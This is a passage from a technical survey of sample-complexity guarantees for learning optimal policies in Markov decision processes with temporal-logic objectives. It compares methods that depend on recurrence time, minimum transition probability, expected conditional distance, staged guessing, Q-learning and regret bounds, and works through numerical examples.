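The permitted error per transition is 0.05/(12 · 19) ≈ 0.00022, so the formula gives k ≈ 71 million. Visiting each of the 48 state-action pairs k times takes about 3.4 billion steps, although the algorithm can stop earlier. The resulting policy is guaranteed, with 90 per cent confidence, to be within 6ε = 0.3 of optimal. The theorem on poor policies allows up to 1.3 × 10¹³ steps with a policy more than 0.45 below optimal.

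The program took about 40 minutes on a laptop processor, and the researchers never observed a run that returned a suboptimal policy. They suggest that k may be larger than necessary. Much of the excess comes from the proof. With the 4ε guarantee, ε could be 0.075 for the same total of 0.3, and with the bound over sets of successors, k would be below 500,000.

The second experiment varied k on a chain of states, where one action moves to the next state and the other reaches an accepting sink with probability 1/2ˢ from the s-th state. With N = 8, A = 2, T = 8, ε = 1/60 and δ = 1/10, the formula gives k ≈ 43 million for a policy within 0.1 of optimal. The researchers ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k up to this, and found that a small k was typically enough.

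This is expected for this chain, because each exit is twice as likely to succeed as the next, so rough estimates are enough to pick the best one. In the gridworld, every basic outcome of a move has a probability of at least 0.2. Neither experiment includes a rare transition that decides which policy is best, and a small k would fail in a process that had one. In the exit example with p = 0.001, for example, k = 100 would make b look perfectly safe 90 per cent of the time.

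### Who could know the recurrence time

The user has to supply the recurrence time T or an upper bound on it. Palasamudram and colleagues call T a mixing time and list it among the parameters that are typically unknown, which limits the use of such guarantees.

The recurrence time can be harder to bound than Fu and Topcu's mixing time because it depends on every memoryless policy and on every state of each recurrent set. Suppose a patrolling robot enters a harmless self-test state with probability one in a million per step and then resumes its patrol. The self-test doesn't affect whether the robot satisfies the specification, so if the patrol already satisfies it, the mixing time is 0. But two rounds must include two self-tests, so the recurrence time for ε = 0.05 is about 4.7 million steps. A slow part of the process that only a poor policy would enter also increases the recurrence time.

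Data alone cannot provide a valid value of T. In the exit example, if T is too small, a run of b that stays in the working state for T steps looks exactly like a run that has settled there. If a method could always compute a valid T from a number of samples fixed in advance, combining it with ω-PAC would contradict the impossibility theorem.

As with the support, an engineer is more likely to know T for a protocol than for a physical machine. A protocol's documented timeouts and message-loss rates may show how long its slowest relevant cycle takes, but bounding T for a machine means bounding how rare its faults can be.

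Perez and colleagues also derive a bound from the minimum transition probability:

T ≤ 2N · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_minᴺ).

The bound on the recurrence time T relies on a run being able to visit all states along a path of N steps. This has probability at least p_minᴺ, so enough attempts will include two successes. With 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 7 × 10¹¹ steps. The number of samples per state-action pair, k, grows with T², so a planner with two actions and δ = 0.1 would need about 6.5 × 10²⁸ samples per pair. For the gridworld, taking p_min as 0.2, the bound on T is about 2 × 10¹⁰, while the actual recurrence time is 19.

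The proof also does not account for the fact that a path of N steps may be too short to visit every state. If nine states are each connected only to a central hub, visiting them all takes at least 16 steps. Considering one state at a time solves this, because a run can reach any given state of its recurrent set within N − 1 steps with probability at least p_minᴺ⁻¹. Two rounds require at most 2N such successes, which gives about 2.5 × 10¹¹ steps in the 10-state example.

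A better proof could not entirely remove the exponential growth in N, because each extra rung in the ladder example doubles the time needed even though p_min is 0.5. A planner given only p_min can therefore satisfy ω-PAC's assumption, but usually with a T so large that it could never collect the required samples.

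## Sample bounds that assume a minimum transition probability

Perez and colleagues use the minimum transition probability, p_min, only to bound the recurrence time, and the resulting sample sizes are usually impractically large. A planner can also apply p_min directly to single transitions. If every existing transition has probability at least p_min, one that has not appeared after enough trials probably does not exist. The planner can therefore learn from data which transitions exist (the support), and only the numerical reachability problem remains.

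### The absence test

Suppose a state-action pair has a transition with probability at least p_min. The probability that n visits to the pair all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

At δ = 0.05, this gives 299 visits for p_min = 0.01 and 2,995 for p_min = 0.001. For small p_min, n is close to ln(1/δ)/p_min, which grows at the same rate as the lower bound in the impossibility proof. Dividing p_min by ten therefore requires about ten times as many visits, while dividing δ by ten adds only about 2.3/p_min visits.

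The confidence level limits how often the test misses a transition that exists. It is not the probability that the transition is absent, which would depend on a prior.

In the exit example, 1,000 trials without an exit were not enough to certify a lower bound above 0, because the exit probability p could still have been positive but tiny. If the planner knows that p is either 0 or at least 0.001, it can certify a satisfaction probability of 1 at 95 per cent confidence after 2,995 trials without an exit. After 2,994 trials, the certified bound is still 0.

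With many transitions, the planner must divide δ among them. A pair has at most 1/p_min successors, because their probabilities sum to 1. A planner that tests m pairs can therefore allow each possible transition an error probability of δ · p_min/m. The two-action exit example has three pairs, counting the one in the failure state. At p_min = 0.001, the number of visits per pair therefore rises from 2,995 to about 11,000. For the same process, the formula of Perez and colleagues gave about 36 billion.

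The specification does not change p_min, since the automaton adds no randomness.

### Recognising a recurrent set during a run

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) applies this test to Markov chains, and so to any MDP with a fixed memoryless policy. The method follows a run and records the graph of the transitions taken so far. If the run is moving within a set of states and has found no way out, that set is a *candidate* for a recurrent set. If the set is not recurrent, at least one of its states has an exit with probability at least p_min. The probability that the run visits this state k times without taking the exit is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01, 500 visits to each state of the candidate are enough for 99 per cent confidence, however large the rest of the chain is.

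A run may pass through many sets that look closed for a while, and each adds a chance of error. The number of these candidates is not known in advance, so the method requires more visits for each new one. If the permitted error halves each time, for example, each candidate needs 69 more visits than the previous one at p_min = 0.01. The visits that made a set a candidate do not count towards its test, because the method used them to select the set.

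Once the method has identified the recurrent set, it can stop the run and determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The number of runs needed then depends only on the desired accuracy. The resulting certificate is like the one Perez and colleagues obtain from runs of a fixed length T, with a small extra error for runs that the method misclassifies. The user does not have to supply T, because each run stops once its recurrent set is identified.

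### The first method that also chooses the policy

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, extend and correct a method for MDPs that they first published in 2014. The method needs p_min, runs from the initial state, and an upper bound on the number of actions. For every state-action pair, it stores an upper and a lower value for the best probability of reaching the target, without estimating transition probabilities. These values start at 1 and 0, except where that best probability is already known.

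The method follows the actions with the highest upper values. After m visits to a state-action pair, it averages the upper values of the states that followed, and lowers the pair's current upper value if the average is clearly below it. It raises the lower values in the same way, and stops when the upper and lower values of the initial state differ by less than ε.

The number m is extremely large. With S states, the smallest change that the method takes into account is

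ε̄ = ε · p_minˢ / (6S),

and m is proportional to 1/ε̄², apart from a logarithm. The factor p_minˢ arises because a change at one end of a chain of S states may affect the value at the other end with a weight of only p_minˢ. For the three-state rare-exit example with p_min = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method makes its first update after about 5 × 10²³ visits. Ashok and colleagues calculate that a 272-state model of a consensus protocol would need about 10³³⁸ steps.

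End components also need separate treatment, because upper bounds there can stay at 1 forever. Brázdil and colleagues accept a set of state-action pairs as an end component if each pair appears at least i times in a path of 2i³ steps. For a policy with three actions and p_min = 0.01, their error bound is vacuous until i reaches about 27 billion, whereas the absence test needs 299 visits per pair for the same p_min at 95 per cent confidence.

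Brázdil and colleagues present the method as a proof that finite runs can give guarantees for unlimited horizons. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ), the number of actions and p_min⁻ˢ. They also report that the 2014 proof was wrong. It applied a tail bound for independent events to dependent ones, and it included the claim that the method eventually follows a near-optimal policy, which is not always true. They found a similar mistake in the 2006 paper on delayed Q-learning that their method builds on. The new proof shows that the upper and lower values are correct and that they meet.

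### Values that close in on each other

Ashok and colleagues keep the upper and lower values but calculate them from transition counts. For each observed transition, they subtract a one-sided Hoeffding width from the observed frequency and use the result, p̲, as a lower estimate of its probability. The estimates for one pair usually add up to less than 1. The method counts the missing probability as certain failure in the lower value L and as certain success in the upper value U:

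L(s, a) = Σ p̲(s, a, s′) · L(s′)

U(s, a) = Σ p̲(s, a, s′) · U(s′) + 1 − Σ p̲(s, a, s′)

Suppose an action leads to the goal or to a trap with probability 0.5 each, and one of five trials reached the goal. With an error probability of 0.1 per transition, the Hoeffding width is 0.48. The lower bounds are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the trap, so the upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal is already 0.68. After 500 trials, the interval for that probability is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The older method would need more than a billion steps for its first update.

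This calculation already accounts for successors that have not yet appeared, because their probability is part of the missing share. The method needs the absence test for end components. Suppose a robot can move back and forth between two rooms, neither of which is the goal. However many updates the method makes, each room keeps an upper value of 1 because the other room has an upper value of 1. The method therefore lowers both to the upper value of the best action that leads out, or to 0 if there is none. It does this only once every action that seems to stay in the two rooms has been tried often enough to pass the absence test. Counts from earlier runs remain valid, so the planner need not repeat the test in each run.

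Ashok and colleagues study only reachability, where the planner recognises the goal on reaching it. For an LTL formula, the planner must also find the accepting end components, so the absence test can affect the lower value as well. The lower value for F goal can rise as soon as runs reach the goal, but for G ¬fail it stays at 0 until the test confirms an end component without failures. If the stated p_min is wrong, the certified lower bound for G ¬fail could therefore be invalid, whereas for F goal the error mainly puts the upper value at risk.

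The method alternates between simulating runs and recalculating the values. The first calculation may use an error probability of δ/2, the next δ/4, and so on, which keeps the total below δ.

The proof has a gap that is easy to repair. Ashok and colleagues argue that the absence tests need no share of δ because an overlooked exit would contradict their probability estimates. This relies on p_min being larger than the combined Hoeffding widths of a pair's transitions, but at p_min = 0.01 the width for just one transition can be 0.07 when the test is complete. Reserving half of δ for the absence tests closes the gap and adds about 69 visits per pair. The proof also treats the number of visits to each pair as fixed, although it depends on where earlier visits led. The intervals of Kueffner and colleagues avoid this problem because they are valid at every sample size.

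### A guarantee at any time

The user can stop the method at any time, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the best achievable true value lies between the current lower and upper values of the initial state. This *anytime guarantee* does not bound the width of the interval, which starts as 0 to 1 and may still be 0 to 1 when the user stops.

A narrow interval [L, U] provides both kinds of guarantee for a policy. The policy that is best when all missing probability counts as failure has a true value of at least L. No policy can do better than U, so this policy is also within U − L of the optimum. That difference is ε, which the user learns at the end instead of choosing at the start.

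Ashok and colleagues also prove that a suitable schedule of simulations reaches any chosen ε, but the schedule in the proof is too long to run in practice. The proof uses slightly wider intervals than the experiments did, and they do not settle whether the version they tested always converges.

### What knowing the support is worth

Ashok and colleagues compare a planner given only p_min with one also given the number of successors of each state-action pair. Once the second planner has observed that many distinct successors of a pair, the pair's support is certain and the planner needs no absence test. In the two-action exit example, it can identify the safe action after one trial because that action has only one successor.

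Knowing the support also tightens the bounds on the values. The missing probability must belong to the known successors, so the method can assign it the lowest or highest value among them instead of 0 or 1. If all successors are certain to reach the goal, the value is 1 even when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

The main experiment covered 16 combinations of model and property, 11 with MDPs and 5 with two-player games, and allowed 30 minutes for each. With p_min alone, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in 6 cases and stayed at [0, 1] in 5. With the number of successors as well, it was narrower than 0.1 within six minutes in 14 cases, and in 8 of these the method found the exact value. The table shows some of the intervals, including one for a Markov chain from a further set of tests.

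| Model | States | True value | p_min only | Number of successors known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 498 | 0.5511 | 0.5477–0.5564 | 0.5508–0.5514 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.1083 | 0.0694–0.2404 | 0.1039–0.1133 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 1 | 0.1332–1 | 1 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 1 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Haddad–Monmege chain | 41 | 0.7 | 0–1 | 0.1086–0.987 |

The wireless network and the dining philosophers have a true value of 1, which can be shown from the graph without accurate probabilities. The value of the Haddad–Monmege chain depends on the probabilities, and its interval remained very wide even with the extra information.

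The size of a model explains little about how hard it is for the method. Using only p_min, the method got within 0.03 of the true value on a 27,766-state model after exploring 4 per cent of the states. Ashok and colleagues expect more difficulty with large end components that have rarely visited parts, because the absence test needs enough visits to every state-action pair in the component. If a run visits one pair only once in a thousand steps, 299 visits take about 299,000 steps.

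### Using a simulator

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* assumes a lower bound on the transition probabilities and access to a simulator. The planner identifies accepting end components from samples and reduces the remaining problem to reaching one of them. It also accounts for action costs by choosing a low-cost policy among those that satisfy the formula with the highest probability.

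With a simulator, the number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, a product model with N = 100 states, 4 actions and p_min = 0.01 has 400 state-action pairs with at most 100 successors each, so it has at most 40,000 possible transitions. If we allow an error probability of 0.05 for finding the support and another 0.05 for estimating the probabilities, the absence test needs 1,353 samples per pair.

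To estimate the probabilities, the planner can use Chatterjee's continuity bound, which requires each estimate to have a small relative error. A Chernoff bound, which controls relative errors, shows that about

(48N² / (p_min · ε²)) · ln(2M/0.05)

samples per pair are enough for a policy within ε of the optimum, where M is the number of possible transitions. This is polynomial in N, 1/ε and 1/p_min. At ε = 0.1, however, it comes to about 70 billion samples per pair, so in this calculation the support accounts for almost none of the cost.

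In *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) consider a plan of this kind for long-run average reward and reject it as unusable in practice. It requires the same precision for every transition, including those that hardly affect the result, and it assumes the worst possible graph. They instead extend the approach of Ashok and colleagues to average reward, again requiring only p_min to be known about the transitions. Their method calculates the interval from the actual counts and concentrates on the parts of the process that matter most.

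Exponential growth can be unavoidable without a simulator even if p_min is large, as in the ladder example. A simulator lets the planner sample the transitions at the highest rung without climbing there first.

### Better statistics

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much these approaches would improve with better statistical methods. Their baseline was the approach of Ashok and colleagues, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides δ equally among the transitions.

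Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced the number of samples needed to estimate all transitions by a factor of 1.28 on average. Using the structure of the transition graph reduced it further. If a state-action pair has two successors, for example, one interval is enough because the two probabilities add up to 1. If a state has only one incoming transition, the planner can use a single estimate for the probability of entering that state and then moving to a particular successor. Combined with a tighter interval than Hoeffding's, the improvements that work for any set of goal states reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.75 on average.

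The gains were much larger when the planner also used the goal to ignore irrelevant transitions. For nine combinations of model and goal, Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated the baseline interval from a fixed data set, then looked for the smallest part of the data that gave their method an interval at least as narrow. Their method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and over 10 times fewer in six cases. For one version of a network configuration protocol, it needed 455 samples to match the baseline's interval from 61,140. In these experiments, the planner knew the support. A planner given only p_min must establish the support before it can use the graph in this way.

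Tighter intervals also make it easier to establish that every successor has been observed. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a test that adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all observed successors. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another successor. (The paper gives the threshold as p_min, which must be a mistake.) If all visits have led to the same successor and p_min is 0.01, a one-sided Hoeffding interval reaches this threshold after about 15,000 visits at 95 per cent confidence. The one-sided exact binomial interval reaches it after 299, the same number as the absence test.

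Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval with continuity correction, a refinement of the normal approximation, but it is unsafe. They state that it always reaches the stated confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with their paper, classifies it as unsound because its coverage can be too low when the confidence level is high and the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Planners often work under these conditions, since dividing δ among many transitions makes each share tiny.

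The corrected Wilson interval can be wrong far more often than a planner allows. Suppose the planner allows a one-in-a-million chance that the interval for a transition misses its true probability, and it sees the transition once in 1,000 trials. The lower end of the interval is then about 0.00001. A transition with a true probability of 0.000009 appears at least once in 0.9 per cent of samples of 1,000 trials, and the interval is wrong each time, so the error rate is about 9,000 times the permitted one. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which needed nearly the same number of samples in the experiments.

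### Where p_min could come from

Daca and colleagues consider knowing p_min a light assumption in many realistic cases. They mention chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are typically known, and models written for the PRISM model checker, where p_min is easy to infer from the code without constructing all the states. Budde and colleagues likewise assume that a lower bound can be read from the model's source.

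However, when p_min can be read from source code, the other probabilities usually can be too. The process is then known but too large to analyse exactly. Sampling is useful for such models, and p_min is reliable there. For a physical machine, p_min is as hard to justify as a recurrence time, because it must not exceed the probability of the rarest fault.

A value of p_min read from code can be too small to be useful. If ten independent devices each fail with probability 0.01 in a step, the transition in which they all fail at once has probability 10⁻²⁰, which would make the general bounds useless. The absence test requires only a lower bound on the probability of leaving the set in question. If any failure leads out of the set, that probability is about 0.096. An engineer may therefore be able to justify a much higher value for the test than the probability of the rarest transition.

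### When the stated value is too high

The guarantee can fail if p_min is set too high, but a value that is too low only increases the number of visits, which is proportional to 1/p_min. Suppose a user sets p_min = 0.001 in the exit example, and the planner certifies a satisfaction probability of 1 if no exit occurs in 2,995 trials. The table shows how often the planner issues this certificate even though the true satisfaction probability is 0.

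| True exit probability | False certificates |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.0005 | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 74% |
| 0.00001 | 97% |

If the true probability is c times smaller than the stated minimum, the error rate rises from δ to about δ^(1/c). Lowering δ is therefore a poor remedy for a stated minimum that is too high. With a stated minimum of 0.001 and δ set to one in a million, the planner runs about 13,800 trials, but if the true exit probability is 0.0001, it still issues a false certificate 25 per cent of the time.

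As with any missing transition, the damage is large mainly when the overlooked one leads out of an apparent end component.

Data cannot confirm that p_min is low enough, because a transition rarer than p_min may not have appeared yet. They can still show that p_min is too high, for instance if a transition occurs once in 100,000 trials although the stated minimum is 0.001.

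## Bounds that use other quantities or estimate them during learning

A planner cannot confirm a stated mixing time, recurrence time or p_min from data. Some methods instead use a quantity that the user may choose freely. In others, the planner guesses the missing quantity and revises the guess as it learns. These planners eventually find an optimal policy, but have no guarantee for the policy they hold at any given moment.

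### Expected conditional distance

In *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) bound the number of samples in terms of how long successful runs take. They define a run's length as the number of steps until it first reaches the target, or 0 if it never does. The *expected conditional distance* (ECD) of a policy is the average length over all its runs, and the ECD of an MDP is the smallest ECD of any optimal policy.

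In the rare-exit example with a and b both 0.001, half of the runs reach the goal, taking 500 steps on average, so the ECD is 250. If runs that never arrive are counted as infinitely long, the average time to reach the goal is infinite.

The ECD can be large even in a small process. Svoboda and colleagues use a chain in which each step leads to the next state with probability p and otherwise back to the start, like the ladder example. The last state is the target. If tᵢ is the ECD from state i, then

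tᵢ = 1 + p · tᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p) · t₀, with a value of 0 at the target.

For four states and p = 0.1, working backwards gives t₂ = 1 + 0.9t₀, then t₁ = 1.1 + 0.99t₀, and then t₀ = 1.11 + 0.999t₀, so t₀ = 1,110. For n states, the ECD is 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ⁻¹.

### Why learning must depend on it

In the lower-bound construction, the process takes ℓ − 1 steps on average to get from the start to a decision state, where one action leads to the target and the other to a trap. With probability at least 2δ, the run has not reached the decision state after (1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2) steps. If this probability were smaller, repeated attempts of that length would reach the decision state in at most ℓ − 2 steps on average, because the start is the state farthest from it.

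Until then, the planner can only guess which action is right. If it returns a policy after every step and chance decides which action leads to the target, at least half of these policies are wrong with probability at least 1/2. So for ε below 1/2, with probability at least δ, at least

½ · (1 − 2δ) · (ℓ − 2)

of the policies are not near-optimal. For ℓ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 449 policies.

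Svoboda and colleagues state that the bound holds even if the planner knows the graph. Their graph shows which states can follow which, but not under which action. A planner that knew the full support could identify the right action immediately, unless both actions can lead to both destinations, as in the variant of the impossibility proof with identical supports. The bound also relies on run access, because a planner with a simulator could sample the decision state directly.

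A large ECD does not always make learning hard. The chain above has only one action, so its only policy is optimal from the start.

### The algorithm and the user's choice of ℓ

The algorithm takes ℓ as input and explores outwards from the initial state. As long as some policy can reach an unexplored state within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7n) in the estimated model, where n is the number of states, the algorithm goes there and samples every action. When no such policy remains, it computes a near-optimal policy on the estimated model among those with an ECD of at most ℓ, looking only 4ℓ/ε steps ahead. This is far enough because a policy that reaches the target after more than 4ℓ/ε steps with probability above ε/4 would have an ECD above ℓ.

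The expected number of samples grows as n⁶Aℓ³/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. Svoboda and colleagues call their results tight only in the sense that both bounds are polynomial in ℓ, since the lower bound grows as ℓ and the upper bound as ℓ³. For the four-state chain and ε = 0.1, the algorithm visits each state-action pair about 3 × 10¹² times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

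They also say that the result makes no assumptions about the environment. This is true because the guarantee compares the algorithm's policy only with policies whose ECD is at most ℓ, so it holds in every MDP for any ℓ. It is the ordinary PAC guarantee if ℓ is at least the ECD of the MDP, but if ℓ is smaller, the policy may be far from optimal.

The process M₁ from the impossibility proof has an ECD of 1,000 when p = 0.001. If the user sets ℓ = 15, the best permitted policy chooses the right action for about 183 steps and then switches to the wrong one, because later successes would raise its ECD above 15. This policy reaches the goal with probability 0.17, whereas always choosing the right action would reach it with probability 1.

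The parameter ℓ therefore acts as a soft deadline. A user who has such a deadline needs no knowledge of the process, but a user who wants the best policy without a deadline must still know that ℓ is large enough. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the ECD to two-player games and describes a small ECD as an assumption. This assumption excludes games in which every optimal strategy has to wait exponentially long.

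The guarantee covers only reaching a target that the planner can identify. For G ¬fail, the planner must first find the accepting end components, and the ECD does not measure how hard that is. In the two-action exit example, the ECD is 0 however rare the exit is, just like the mixing time.

### Recurrence with a constraint

*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) adds a second specification as a constraint. The planner maximises the probability of satisfying the first specification among policies that satisfy the second with at least a given probability. In one example, action a is always safe and reaches the target half of the time, while action b is more likely to reach it but enters an unsafe state 40 per cent of the time. If a run must stay safe with probability at least 0.9, the best policy chooses b with probability 0.25.

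The policy may have to make its random choice once and keep to it. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms. It must visit the first room infinitely often with the highest possible probability, but also abandon that room for good with probability 0.9. It can do both by choosing a room at random at the start and staying there. A memoryless policy that chooses at random again at each step visits the first room infinitely often with probability either 0 or 1.

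The simulator bound of about 1/r + B/ε² samples per state-action pair also covers *constrained recurrence*, where both specifications require infinitely many visits to some set of states. The bound depends mainly on B, which limits the average time policies take to settle. The planner must identify the largest end components from the observed transitions, merge each into a single state, and solve the remaining reachability problem. Transitions inside end components have probability at least r, and the 1/r term accounts for the samples needed to observe them.

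The exits need no separate assumption. If an action leads out of a largest end component with probability q, a policy that keeps returning to that action takes at least 1/q steps on average to settle, so q is at least 1/B. In the two-action exit example with p = 0.001, B is 1,000, and about 4,400 samples per pair are enough to identify the end components with 95 per cent confidence.

When neither B nor r is known, Wagner and colleagues replace B with an estimate that increases with the number of samples. After N samples per pair, the planner uses N^(1/4) for B and N^(−1/4) for ε. With probability 1, both the constraint violation and the loss in the main objective go to zero as N grows. However, if B is 1,000, the estimate is too low until N reaches 10¹², and the planner cannot detect when it has become high enough.

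### Guessing p_min in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues use the same idea for p_min and reachability. In stage k, the planner sets its guess for p_min, the permitted error ε and the permitted failure probability δ all to 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates runs and uses the method of Ashok and colleagues to calculate upper and lower values, as if the guess were correct. It then extracts a deterministic memoryless policy and starts the next stage.

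The proof that this converges has three steps:

1. At some stage, the guess falls below the true p_min. From then on, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, a policy within ε of the optimum must be optimal.
3. The permitted failure probabilities add up to a finite number. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages then fail, with probability 1.

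In M₁ with p = 0.001, the two deterministic memoryless policies have values 1 and 0, so the gap is 1. The guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards, and the probability that any of those stages returns the wrong policy is at most 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + …, or about 0.002.

Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the gap in terms of the number of states, the number of actions and the denominators of the transition probabilities. For M₁ this bound is about 2⁻¹³⁸, which would guarantee exact optimality at stage 138 instead of stage 10. The number of simulated runs is pessimistic too, because the proof covers cases where a single run finds some transition with a probability exponentially small in the number of states.

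Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, had already proved convergence for all LTL specifications by translating them into long-run average rewards. In their result, the policies' values converge to the optimum, whereas the staged method eventually returns only optimal policies. Palasamudram and colleagues present this as a much stronger guarantee. But the two guarantees are equivalent for a method that returns only deterministic memoryless policies. There are finitely many such policies, so their values can converge to the optimum only if every policy returned after some point is optimal. The staged analysis also shows which properties of the process determine when that point is reached.

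### Why the planner cannot tell that it has arrived

The stage at which the guarantee begins depends on the true p_min and on the gap, and the planner knows neither. It cannot use its own upper and lower values to check whether the guarantee has begun, because those values are valid only if its current guess is valid.

Suppose action a leads to the goal or a trap with probability 0.5 each. Action b leads to a waiting state, from which the system moves to the goal with probability one in a million per step. The best policy chooses b and succeeds with probability 1. In stage 10, an absence test with error probability 2⁻¹⁰ needs about 7,100 visits to the waiting state, and the probability that none of them leads to the goal is 0.993. If none does, the planner treats the waiting state as an end component without a goal and chooses a. With enough samples of a, the upper and lower values approach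 0.5.

The policy and the values may look settled for many stages. By stage 17, the test needs about 1.5 million visits. These reveal the exit with probability 0.79, and if they do, the planner changes its policy. The data up to that point would probably have looked the same if the waiting state had no exit, in which case choosing a would have been right. At every later stage, the planner could still have missed a smaller exit probability. Akshay and colleagues note that knowing p_min removes this obstacle.

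In experiments on nine standard models, the returned policies reached their final success rate at a median of stage 2. At that stage, the method permits an error of 0.25 with probability 0.25, so the guarantee does not explain this early success. On the dining-philosophers model, the upper and lower values began to converge only around stage 16. A planner may therefore find a good policy long before it has any evidence that the policy is good, even if the guess for p_min is right.

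### Q-learning without end components

*Q-learning* estimates the value of each state-action pair directly, without estimating transition probabilities. After a transition from s to s′ under action a, it moves the estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards the highest estimate at s′. The usual convergence proof relies on discounting. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) prove that Q-learning converges to the undiscounted reachability values if the process has no end components other than final states. The planner does not need to know any numerical property of the process.

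The restriction rules out policies that put off the outcome forever. Let T(s) be the longest average time that any policy takes to reach a final state from s. One step uses up one unit of this time, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. If the error at each next state s′ is at most c · T(s′), an exact update therefore leaves an error of at most c · (T(s) − 1) at s. All errors, measured relative to T, shrink by at least the factor

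1 − 1/max T.

In the rare-exit example, T is 500 and the factor is 0.998, so the process behaves as if that were its discount factor. The random errors from sampling single transitions average out if the planner visits every pair infinitely often and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate.

If there is an end component, T is infinite and the argument fails. The estimates for two connected rooms can then keep each other too high, as happens with the upper values of Ashok and colleagues. For example, suppose an exit from one room reaches the goal with probability 0.5. An early success can push the estimates for both rooms up to 1, and they can stay there even after the estimate for the exit has fallen to 0.5.

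Chang and Bansal describe MDPs without end components as a building block, because a standard procedure merges each end component into a single state. But applying the procedure requires knowing which end components exist, which requires information about the support. They applied the procedure to three of their nine test models before learning started, and name the extension to arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

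The restriction does not make a PAC guarantee possible either. In M₁ and M₂, every policy eventually leaves g, so neither process has an end component apart from its final states. The impossibility proof still applies, because T = 1/p has no upper limit.

A variant that stores each run and updates backwards from its end converged on all nine test models. On the six with a true value of 1, it needed between 5 and 215 samples to bring the error permanently below 0.01. The staged method achieved this on only two of the nine models, with 28 million and 930 million samples.

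The comparison favours Q-learning. Its first update of a pair copies the value of the next state, so one successful run can set the estimates along the way to 1, which happens to be correct for these six models. Two models with values of about 0.55 and 0.5 took roughly 10,000 and 10 million samples. For the staged method, Chang and Bansal measured the error of the midpoint between upper and lower bounds that must hold with high confidence. Q-learning gives no such interval. The researchers stopped its runs by comparing the estimates with the exact values, which a planner in an unknown process does not have.

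### Regret

Majumdar and colleagues bound the planner's losses while it learns. If it uses policy πₖ in episode k, its *regret* after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ (V* − V(πₖ)), with the sum over k from 1 to K.

A method is *regret-free* if the average regret R(K)/K goes to zero. If the average is 0.01, at most a tenth of the episodes can have used a policy more than 0.1 below the optimum, so a past policy picked at random is within 0.1 of the optimum with probability at least 0.9. But a regret-free method can keep using bad policies forever. For example, it can use the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because these episodes become a vanishing share of the total. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore consider regret a weaker guarantee than theirs, although theirs doesn't limit the losses before convergence.

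The method first handles *reach-avoid* specifications, which require a run to reach a goal without entering a bad state. At the start of each episode, the planner collects all models that are plausible given the data. After n visits to a state-action pair, a plausible distribution over next states may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

√( 8S · ln(2An/δ) / n ),

where S is the number of states. For three states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 visits, this is 0.52, so a plausible model may shift up to 0.26 of probability from some next states to others. With high probability, the true process is among the plausible models in every episode.

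The planner chooses whichever of these models has the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, and follows the best policy for that model. As with the optimistic sink, this *optimistic policy* either does well or produces data that rule out the model it was based on. An episode ends at the goal or at a deadline, and a run that enters a bad state restarts within the same episode. The planner makes the deadline long enough that, under the optimistic model, the probability of reaching the goal in time approaches 1 over the episodes. The proof counts the full loss of 1 for every episode that misses its deadline, and shows that such episodes become rare.

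With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the largest term in the regret bound is

8S · √( 8AKα · ln(2AKα/δ) ),

where α is the longest deadline so far. Since α grows only logarithmically with K, the regret grows roughly as √K, and the average regret as 1/√K. However, the bound on α is

α ≤ 3Λ · ln(2√K), with Λ = S · ln(δ/6) / ln(1 − p_minˢ).

For small p_min, Λ is proportional to 1/p_minˢ. In M₁ with p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, Λ is about 14 billion, and the full bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 10²⁰ episodes. By comparison, 2,302 samples are enough to tell M₁ from M₂.

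For general LTL, the planner must first learn the support. The sample bound for this stage is also exponential in S but does not depend on K, so the stage does not change how the regret grows with K. The planner then treats accepting end components as goals and non-accepting ones as bad states.

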